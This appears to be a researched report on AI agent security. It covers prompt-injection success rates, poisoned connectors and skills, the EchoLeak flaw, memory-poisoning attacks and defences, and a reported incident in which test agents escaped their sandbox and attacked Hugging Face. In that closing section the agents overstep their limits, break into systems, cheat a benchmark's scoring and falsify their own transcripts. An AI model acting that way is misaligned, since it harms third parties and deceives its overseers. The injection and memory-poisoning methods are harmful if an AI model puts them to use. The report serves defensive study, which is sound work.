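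But real attempts are rarely independent, because some agents and tasks are harder to attack than others, so the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success. Suppose that half of an attacker's targets follow an injection 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average rate is still 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts against a randomly chosen target succeeds about 43% of the time, and more attempts can never raise that above 50%.

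The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 levels off in a similar way. The first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 79% by the eighth, but the attacker needed 200 attempts to reach that rate. Almost every attack may have failed in some scenarios, or later attempts may have repeated ideas that had already failed. The gap between the calculated and measured rates is smaller on the newer benchmark. For Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, a 0.6% success rate per attempt would imply 8.6% after 15 independent attempts, and Anthropic reports 6.5%.

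An attacker who can see how an agent responds can use each failure to improve the next attempt, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. This applies more to a company's private invoice agent than to a product that anyone can buy and study.

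Many agents can also fail at once. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. At a 1% success rate, an attacker might expect to hijack ten of the thousand agents. But if the agents all use the same model and similar instructions, the email may hijack almost all of them or almost none. The average is still ten, but the worst case is much worse for a supplier whose product runs in all thousand companies.

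Layered defences protect less when the layers miss the same attacks. Anthropic's coding agent checks incoming content for likely injections and separately checks proposed actions for danger. If each check missed 10% of attacks independently, 1% would pass both, but if the checks tended to miss the same unusual attacks, the figure could approach 10%. A company therefore needs to know how often attacks pass both checks, which it can't work out from each check's miss rate alone.

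### Compromised tools, connectors and skills

A company that filtered its incoming mail perfectly would still depend on the people who supply its agent's tools. The agent's supply chain includes the model, the harness, the connectors that link the agent to other services and the skills that users install. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, for doing a particular job.

An attacker can use a connector in two ways. Malicious code in a connector runs with whatever access the connector has, so it doesn't need to fool the model. Malicious text in a tool's description works by prompt injection, but it arrives through a channel the company has already approved. A scanner that looks for hostile code may miss this text because it is ordinary prose.

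Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and warns that an agent can't distinguish a malicious tool server from a legitimate one. Chu traces every attack on tool use in the survey to what he calls "principal trust inversion", which in effect means that the agent gives outside material the authority that belongs to the person or company it works for. Dehghantanha describes a related danger in which an attacker takes control of a legitimate service, such as an email account the agent uses, and sends instructions through it.

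OpenClaw shows how these weaknesses can accumulate in one system. It is an autonomous agent that people instruct through messaging apps and extend with skills from a community of developers. A small core handles memory, planning and execution, while plugins supply most of the other abilities. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the agent's security from start-up to action and found that it loaded plugins without strict integrity checks, trusted what outside services returned, and had privileged access to the computer it ran on.

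In one demonstration, a poisoned skill silently replaced a legitimate function, so an ordinary user request produced output the attacker had chosen. In another, a web page redirected the agent during a harmless task. In a third, a false rule planted in the agent's memory affected later sessions. These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but don't measure how often they succeed.

Deng and colleagues also cite an audit by Liu and colleagues, which found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed tools. Vulnerabilities can come from honest mistakes as well as malice, and some legitimate tools exposed the keys and tokens they used. If each tool had an independent 26% chance of being vulnerable, a company that installed five would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one vulnerable tool.

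OpenClaw's users could also switch off the check on plugins' digital signatures and the sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the machine. A valid signature confirms who published a plugin and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest.

In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial connector for sending email through the Postmark service, had started copying every message to an address its author controlled. Earlier versions had worked normally, and the attack succeeded because users trusted each new version from an unknown publisher. Postmark, which had no part in the package, told users to remove it and to replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

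A signature on the connector would not have prevented the theft, because its publisher was the one stealing the emails. Reviewing the agent's decisions would not have helped either, since the agent only sent a legitimate email to the right person. The connector made the extra copy.

An agent's official software can also contain malicious instructions. In July 2025 an outsider added instructions to a release of Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, for a popular code editor. They were meant to make the agent delete files and cloud resources. The outsider could add them because an access token in Amazon's build process had broader permissions than it needed. Amazon said that an error in the added code kept it from running and that no customer's resources were affected. The company revoked the token, withdrew the release and issued a clean one.

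Both companies responded with ordinary supply-chain security measures: removing the bad version, replacing the exposed credentials and publishing a clean release where one exists. Pinning each tool to a specific version and reviewing changes before installing them, which are also familiar measures, apply to agents too. The review has to cover the tool's descriptions and instructions as well as its code, since any of these can change what the agent does.

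### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-known case of prompt injection in a major enterprise product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and messages. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported the flaw to Microsoft and described it publicly in June 2025.

Copilot was vulnerable because it could draw on an outsider's email and the company's internal material while answering the same question, so text in the email could influence what Copilot did with the internal material. An employee asking an ordinary question could be enough if Copilot retrieved the email as relevant. The employee didn't have to click a link or open an attachment.

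The attack could expose anything Copilot was able to retrieve for that employee, potentially including email, stored files and chat messages. Copilot already had permission to read all of this. It had private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, the combination Willison warns about. Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said it knew of no affected customers. Although no theft has been confirmed, EchoLeak shows that the vulnerability existed in a product large companies were already using, not just in experimental agents.

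Microsoft could patch the particular route by which data left Copilot, as it would any other flaw. But Copilot still has to read email from outsiders to be useful, and the model still receives that email in the same stream as the rest of its input, so data could leak again if there is another route out.

### Better models or better systems?

Some evidence suggests that better models could make prompt injection rare enough to manage. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and from 27.0% to 8.5% between OpenAI's two models. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and in its internal tests of injection through outside content, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

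OpenAI also tested how agents responded when they found a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly, such as by disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it still interacted with the board in 27% of cases.

The internal figures probably overstate the progress against unfamiliar attacks. By those figures, the failure rate per attack fell about eighteenfold, but the rate of success within 15 attempts on the outside benchmark fell only about threefold. The two tests measure different things, but the internal one uses the same kind of automated attacker as OpenAI's training. Old attacks can also keep working. Anthropic found that browser attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded against later models when it switched off the additional safeguards.

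Schneier took the opposite view in August 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) republished: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." The newer results don't refute this if "secure" means no attack can succeed. Dehghantanha likewise advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which would mean the system around the model has to prevent the harm.

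*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a research system that offers some of the best evidence that design can help against prompt injection. One model is given the user's request and writes a plan, but is never given the untrusted content. Another model extracts the information the plan needs from that content, but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks uses that break the company's rules.

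The invoice agent's plan might be to extract the amount, find the purchase order and pay if the two match. An instruction in the email could not add a step, because the system makes the plan before opening the email. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents while enforcing its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Keeping commands separate from data has limits as a defence. A forged invoice can contain a false bank account number and no hidden instruction, and the system will still pass that number along as data. The payment system therefore needs its own list of approved accounts. Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance. If an employee asks an agent to "do whatever the client needs", the agent has to take its steps from the client's email.

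Rules are also difficult to write for agents that work through a screen. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* explains that these agents issue clicks and keystrokes, from which it is hard to infer the purpose of an action. A payment tool can enforce a rule about payments, but a rule about clicks is likely to break when a website changes its layout. Fable 5.1 also followed the most injections in this setting, so model training and system design both offer the least protection for agents that work through a screen.

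Companies already combine the two approaches. Google describes training Gemini against hostile content, using separate models to detect malicious instructions, and adding system-wide safeguards. It claims only that these measures make attacks more difficult and expensive. Google also keeps testing its Workspace products with human attackers and updates the defences as it finds new attack methods.

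The evidence supports using better models to reduce successful injections, but not relying on them where one success would be intolerable. A 0.1% injection success rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but it is too high for an agent that can empty an account, unless an independent control limits how much it can pay.

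## What persists when there is no malware file to remove?

To survive a restart, malware leaves something on the machine, such as a start-up entry, a scheduled task or a new system service. A defender can find that item, delete it and check that it doesn't come back. Defenders who can't be sure of finding everything usually reimage the computer, wiping the disk and reinstalling the system from a clean copy.

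Reimaging a machine doesn't fully remedy even a conventional intrusion, because an intruder with a stolen password can log in to the rebuilt machine. When an agent has been hijacked, reimaging may remove nothing important, because the text that redirected the agent may be in a database that the reinstalled agent reads when it starts its next task. Four things can persist after a hijacked agent's session ends, and most of them can also persist after an overstepping agent's session.

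| What persists | Closest equivalent in an ordinary intrusion | Does reinstalling the agent remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | A start-up entry | Only if someone also erases the memory |
| Credentials and delegated tokens | A stolen password or login session | No, they work until they expire or someone revokes them |
| Scheduled and triggered tasks | A scheduled task on the machine | Not if the schedule or trigger is in another system |
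| Changes the agent made elsewhere | A new account or an altered record | No |

### How a false memory takes hold

Memory poisoning means planting content in an agent's stored memory so that it influences later sessions. It often begins with prompt injection. An ordinary injection stops affecting the model when the session ends and the harness clears the context, but a poisoned memory re-enters the context whenever the harness retrieves it.

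*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a study that identified four ways content can enter an agent's memory: the agent saves something on request, the agent saves something because its standing instructions tell it to, the harness condenses a long history into a summary, or the agent turns a past experience into a procedure. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

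An agent can also trust a memory more than the email it came from. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that the harness adds retrieved memories to the system prompt, the standing instructions that models learn to trust most. Defences that inspect incoming mail and tool results don't examine this text, because it now comes from the agent's own memory store.

The planted content may look like ordinary business information. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document whose payment procedure is valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details but not the expiry date. On 13 July it follows the procedure for a new invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account. An attacker wrote the procedure in this example, but an honest document could cause the same error. The stored note alone would not show whether the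 agent had been hijacked or had made a mistake.

Chen and colleagues ran 310 such cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the harmful outcome in a later task. The test assumes that the attacker's content has already reached the agent, so these figures don't account for how hard it is to get it there.

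Poisoned memory can also change which tools an agent uses. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, gave agents a safe and a risky version of each tool. The agents used the risky version in at least 97% of trials when their memory contained a malicious preference, and in none when it was clean or harmless. The effect lasted for more than 30 rounds and returned after the user had corrected the agent, because the correction left the stored preference in place. The models tested were GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have all since been superseded.

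### Trojan Hippo Bench

The most detailed test of delayed data theft is Trojan Hippo Bench, which first appeared in May 2026. It applies to any agent that meets three conditions:

- It has a memory that lasts between sessions.
- It has a tool that reads untrusted content.
- It has a tool that sends data out.

These attacks resemble Willison's dangerous combination, with memory as both the source of private data and the link between sessions. The agent can read the hostile content in one session and leak the data in another, so a reviewer who checks each session separately may see nothing wrong in the first.

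Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant. It read one hostile email, then completed up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentioned sensitive details about money, health, tax, legal matters or identity. The attack succeeded if the assistant sent those details to the attacker. An automated search refined each attack over up to 40 rounds, and the researchers then tested the best version on cases the search had not seen. Each success rate is an average over 60 runs.

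The researchers tested four kinds of memory: a list of notes that the assistant updates, a popular tool called Mem0 that extracts facts from conversations, a searchable archive of past conversations, and a running history that drops its oldest text when full. With no defence, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80 to 100% of runs after 100 harmless sessions. Against GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 15% of runs with the list, 85% with Mem0, 80% with the archive and 60% with the running history. Without memory, the rates were 5% for Gemini and zero for GPT-5-mini.

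When used unchanged against the larger GPT-5, the attacks developed for GPT-5-mini succeeded in 70% of runs with the archive but in none with Mem0. The larger model helped defend against them in some settings, but attacks adapted to it would probably do better.

Four defences each break the attack at a different point or in a different way:

- **User messages only:** the system remembers what the user wrote and nothing else.
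- **No saving after outside content:** once the assistant has read the inbox, it saves nothing more in that session.
- **Short entries:** the system limits each memory to 80 characters.
- **No sending after outside content:** the assistant can't send anything in a session that has touched the inbox or a memory derived from it.

| Memory (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | No defence | User messages only | No saving after outside content | Short entries | No sending after outside content |
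|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes | 85% | Not applicable | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| Searchable archive | 85% | 5% | 5% | 30% | 0% |
| Running history | 100% | 5% | 0% | Not applicable | 0% |

The zeros in the final column follow from a short proof. Every session starts untainted. It becomes tainted, and stays so, as soon as the agent reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory. Any memory the agent writes takes the session's label, and a tainted session can't send data. For an attack to succeed in a later session, the agent would have to retrieve the planted memory and then send data. But the agent wrote that memory after reading the hostile email, so the memory is tainted, and retrieving it taints the session and blocks sending. The proof holds only if the system never loses track of a label, and it doesn't cover covert ways of sending data.

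This protection makes the agent much less useful. With the searchable archive, Gemini's average success on harmless tasks fell from 99% to 71%, and it failed completely at tasks such as reading an email and replying to it. When the assistant remembered only the user's messages, the average was 89%, but the assistant became much worse at recalling its own earlier suggestions. A company that uses an agent only to read and file mail would lose little by blocking sending, but an agent that answers customers could no longer do its job.

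The test favours the attacker because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions, tools and memory design, and because the models are no longer the best their makers offer. The results also varied widely. When the researchers repeated one setting 20 times with the harmless sessions in a different order, 14 runs reached a 100% success rate and the rest were much lower. Even so, they found no sign that planted memories faded with time.

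### Filters that check a memory before saving it

It takes less work to examine each new entry and reject it if it looks harmful. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini-3 Flash and several open models, and sorted the attacks into three types. In a direct attack, a single entry is harmful on its own. In a split attack, several entries each look plausible but mislead the agent when it retrieves them together. In a dormant attack, an entry has no effect until a particular kind of task comes up.

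| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Second model judges each entry before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Down-ranking unreliable sources on retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The percentages show how often the agent gave the answer the attacker wanted. The consistency check stopped nearly all direct attacks but let through more than a fifth of the split and dormant ones. A filter that checks each entry as it is written has to predict the entry's later effect from that entry alone. In a split attack, the harm comes from a combination of entries that the filter may have approved weeks apart. In a dormant attack, the harm depends on a task nobody has requested yet. A stricter filter would also reject useful notes, because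 many legitimate business rules apply only in particular circumstances.

Among the single defences in the table, down-ranking unreliable sources worked best against split attacks, because these can fail if one piece is lost, but it did little against the other types. Combining defences reduced the overall rate from 62.6% to 10.7% with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks. However, Gao and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks, whereas the attacks in Trojan Hippo Bench adapted to each defence.

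### Recording where a memory came from

Provenance defences record a memory's origin and limit what the agent may do with it. A simple version has each writer add a digital signature, but this doesn't help if the agent reads a hostile document and saves its own summary. The agent wrote the summary, so the signature is valid.

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, describe, also tracks what each entry derives from. For every entry it records:

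- who wrote it and when
- fingerprints of the source material and of the text the model had in view
- a trust level, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external
- the earlier entries it derives from, each with a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence

A signature covers the whole record, and a log keeps a fingerprint of every entry. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log but doesn't remove the original fingerprint, so an intruder can't secretly erase the evidence.

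A derived entry takes the worst trust level among the entries that influenced it strongly. If *w* is the weight of an earlier entry and *τ* is a threshold the company chooses, the rule is:

trust(new entry) = the highest trust number among earlier entries with *w* > *τ*

Suppose an agent summarises a supplier's document, later summarises the summary, and so on. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous link's weight, the fifth has 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary loses its untrusted label and the system treats it as trusted. A threshold of 0.1 would preserve the label. The safest method gives every entry the model had in view a weight of 1, but it also marks notes as untrusted when the outside material barely influenced them.

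The agent can still use untrusted memories to answer questions. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, an independent check examines the trust level of the memories behind the request and the source of important details such as the recipient. It can block the action, ask the user, or replace a suspect detail with one from a trusted source. For example, if the invoice agent remembers an account number from a supplier's email, the check would instead use the number in the company's supplier records.

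In scripted tests of three attack types, signatures alone stopped one and MemLineage stopped all three. Trials with live models were small. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage, though the true rate with MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

The checks take less than a millisecond, so the main drawback is that they can block legitimate actions. MemLineage blocked nothing in four simple harmless workflows. The harder test was 13 sensitive actions that a user might legitimately want but whose context mixed trusted and untrusted material. The agent completed 9 of them with MemLineage, and none under a rule that blocked every sensitive action after contact with outside content. This is a clear gain over the strict rule in Trojan Hippo Bench, but it depends on estimates of influence that can be wrong.

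An attacker can exploit those estimates. If the system fails to detect that an entry came from outside material, it treats the entry as trusted by default. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded origin, but it also blocks some instructions that the user saved directly.

Provenance can't reveal that a memory was correct when stored but is now outdated. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with old company policies and their replacements. One old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. Many such systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves a history for auditors. None of the five enforced the change in every case. Two returned both the old and new policies, one of them only after a change of settings, and both systems ranked the old policy higher.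 Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

That experiment had no attacker, and the old policy came from the company itself, so a check on origin would have passed it. Shen and colleagues instead propose checking whether an entry is still valid each time the agent reads it.

### Memory attacks outside laboratories

Researchers have shown that memory attacks can work on widely used products, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Das and colleagues describe the earlier demonstrations as mostly proofs of concept that vendors soon patched. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, one through poisoned memory.

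The clearest evidence of planted memories being used outside research involves advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different attempts by 31 companies to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. The companies typically added a "summarise with AI" button to a web page, and clicking it also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

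Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which persists on a user's computer to promote products. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a companion to ATT&CK, likewise lists planted memories under persistence, the heading ATT&CK uses for start-up entries created by malware.

The count covers attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. None of these sources describes criminals stealing money or data through poisoned memory. That is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because it could come months after the content was planted and would look like the agent's normal work in the logs.

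### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

A responder can often stop malware and cut off its access by disconnecting the infected computer. But an agent may have handed work or authority to other systems, so OpenAI treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations.

Suppose the invoice agent gives a reporting service a one-hour token to read supplier records on its behalf. If a responder stops the agent ten minutes later, the service can keep reading for another 50 minutes, because stopping the agent doesn't cancel a token it has delegated. If the responder instead revokes the agent's credentials and leaves it running, the agent can't start new work that needs them, but a payment the bank has already accepted may still go through.

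Short-lived credentials reduce the first problem because, unlike permanent keys, they expire. A credential broker, a service that stores keys and issues temporary tokens, can refuse to issue more, but responders still have to deal with the tokens already in circulation.

Triggers are a separate problem. If a responder stops the invoice agent but leaves its email trigger on, the next invoice starts a new session, which loads the same memory and may obtain new credentials. Malware often adds a scheduled task to restart itself, but an attacker doesn't need one here because the company has already set up the trigger.

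### What a full clean-up covers

Cleaning up after a hijacked agent therefore involves more places than the computer it ran on.

| | Infected computer | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Wipe the disk and reinstall | Reinstall the harness, connectors and skills from clean versions |
| Stored influence | Wiping the disk normally removes it | Remove poisoned memories and anything the agent derived from them, including in shared stores |
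| Access | Change any passwords the intruder may have stolen | Revoke the agent's credentials and the tokens it passed to other services |
| Automatic starts | Wiping the disk normally removes them | Switch off schedules and triggers until the memory is clean |
| Effects elsewhere | Check other systems the intruder reached | Review the payments, messages, permissions and records the agent changed |

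Memory is the hardest to repair because good and bad entries are mixed together. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their own memories after a successful poisoning. In 56.1% of cases, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept every required good memory. Replacing the harness's built-in memory with another memory system changed this repair rate by as much as 41 percentage points.

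Responders who know which entries to remove can probably do better. When Gao and colleagues withheld the poisoned entries from agents that had given corrupted answers, between 89% and 96% of the answers became correct. But Gao and colleagues had planted the entries themselves, so they knew where they were. A company would have to find them, which would be much easier with a record of what each memory was derived from.

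Restoring an old backup avoids the search for planted memories, but only if the backup predates the poisoning. The planted memories in Trojan Hippo Bench still worked after 100 sessions. For an agent that runs one session each working day, a company might have to discard 20 weeks of legitimate memories.

Deleting the original entry may also leave behind later entries that it led the agent to save. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent carries out a malicious action, meets no objection, and saves the action as a successful example. The paper proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories and reinforcing good ones, rather than deciding all at once what to delete. If several agents share a memory store, one poisoned entry can influence all of them, and cleaning only the agent where the problem was detected would leave the others exposed.

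Cleaning up after an agent that overstepped is different. There may be no planted content to find, but the agent could have saved its mistake as normal practice. After the unauthorised subscription renewal, for example, the company would need to cancel the contract if it could, and check whether the agent had saved a note to renew such subscriptions in future.

An attacker's agent can keep its memory and harness on the attacker's machines, where the company can't reach them. The company has to remove whatever the agent left in its network, as it would after a human intrusion. The agent may still have notes about the network, so replacing one stolen password would not undo what the attacker has learned.

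In all three cases, some effects will outlast any clean-up. A bank may be able to recall a payment, and an administrator can withdraw a permission, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a customer's medical records to an outsider. OpenAI advises companies to review an agent's lasting effects at the end of each task, as well as after an incident.

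## What can an agent do wrong with no attacker involved?

An agent can cause serious harm while pursuing the goal its company set. The invoice agent's attempt to renew a document-signing subscription is a mild case. OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle an ordinary invoice and then the renewal.

| | Approved invoice | Lapsing subscription | What keeps the action within bounds |
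|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Reviews and submits it | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upwards | A policy on who may approve what |
| Conventional program | Matches it to fixed rules and processes it | Stops, because its rules don't cover the case | The rules themselves |
| Agent | Interprets it and processes it with approved tools | May infer that renewing serves the task and try to pay | Authority limited to the task, and approval from outside the agent |

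All three process ordinary invoices correctly, so a company that tested the agent on those would see no difference between them. They behave differently when something happens that nobody planned for.

A payment system may not catch a contract renewal that falls outside the agent's task, because it usually has no record of that task and can't distinguish paying a bill from committing the company to a new contract. OpenAI therefore recommends tying the agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

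In July 2026, hundreds of agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company. Some of the test tasks probably had no legitimate solution.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

During an OpenAI test, AI agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To see the most its models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from the internet. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and did not intend to release. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public.

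The trouble had started two months earlier, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. In May, some agents in training had tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. They began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed activity on the board and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

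| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared store | An alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | After an alert on 5 July, OpenAI found the takeover, shut the store down and revoked the agents' credentials |
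| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had rebuilt the store and restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 9–13 July | Carried out about 17,600 recorded actions in the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking anyone |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by unknown agents; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
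| 19 July | Took further control of OpenAI's research systems | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July |

The victim therefore found the intrusion before the company whose agents had caused it. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. On 27 June its responders had already traced the activity to the evaluation and seen the message board. After the second alert, they treated the problem as a break-in to one system and repaired that system. Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But the new runs still included tasks with no known solution, so agents had the same reason to look for a way out, and within two days they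 had found another one.

Hugging Face later reconstructed the attack from its logs. The activity was uneven, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total, on 11 July alone, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. The agents combined flaws in Hugging Face's systems with login details that users had left exposed online. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

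According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, collected credentials for other internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private datasets, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. One agent changed a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached a live system.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and the company verified that its published software was clean. At the time, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or products. The agents seem to have avoided destroying things, though they showed no similar restraint about reading and copying. According to Fortune, every destructive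 command they sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was a request for a simulation.

These agents overstepped while pursuing a legitimate goal that OpenAI had set, and no outsider had redirected them. To Hugging Face, they looked like an attacker's agents. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and could not tell which model was behind it. Other companies' overstepping agents therefore belong on a company's list of adversaries, even though nobody intends the attack.

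Security specialists disagreed about how new this was. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which appeared before the detailed reports, argued that only the speed and autonomy were new, and that any defender would recognise the technique of chaining exposed credentials with previously unknown software flaws. SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it, since a story about a dangerously capable model also advertises the model.

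Independent researchers have since confirmed much of what the agents did. SANS was right about the individual actions, and OpenAI likewise concludes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are still the essential defences. But SANS could not have known how many agents took part or how they divided the work, which is the least familiar part of the incident.

### What the agents were looking for

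According to early accounts, the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. OpenAI's technical report still describes the incident largely this way, as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reached a different conclusion in their independent review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

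In ExploitGym, an agent shows that it has broken into a target by submitting a secret string called a flag. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They then wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, though no such check existed. They spent much of their later work making the cheating look legitimate, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

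Hugging Face would have been hard to predict as a target from the agents' task. A threat model that lists only the systems a task needs would miss targets an agent chooses because it is mistaken about how people will judge its work.

The agents understood the rules they broke. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, then joined it anyway because it would help the group's research into cheating. A clearer description of its job might stop the invoice agent, but these agents already had a clear description and disregarded it.

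Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. The reviewers found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases they noticed were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the reviewers, unless those logs and transcripts are separate records. An investigator in a similar case should probably look for a record that the agents couldn't have accessed.

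The review also has important limits. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information, although the reviewers state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They spent six days on site and could not run the internal model. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught errors in the analysis and expect that others remain. The review's broad account is still more convincing than the early one, because it draws on the agents' reasoning during the attack and explains why they kept working after they could produce every answer.

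### Impossible tasks, persistence and messages

OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). This suggests that agents usually went looking for help when they had no legitimate way to finish.

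OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its commercial products do, and agents with larger allowances were more likely to use the message board. The agents also rarely gave up on a task. Companies usually want this persistence because it gets difficult jobs done, but an agent that can't finish legitimately will spend the extra time trying other approaches.

Training had also rewarded this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a test website with a specific update time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine and changed the time directly. The training system rewarded the correct result. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. As in the subscription renewal, the agent had a legitimate goal but lacked a permission it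 needed, and the outcome looked like success to anyone who checked only the result.

After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside their task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's commercial products. The company also ran its automatic reviewer on transcripts from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

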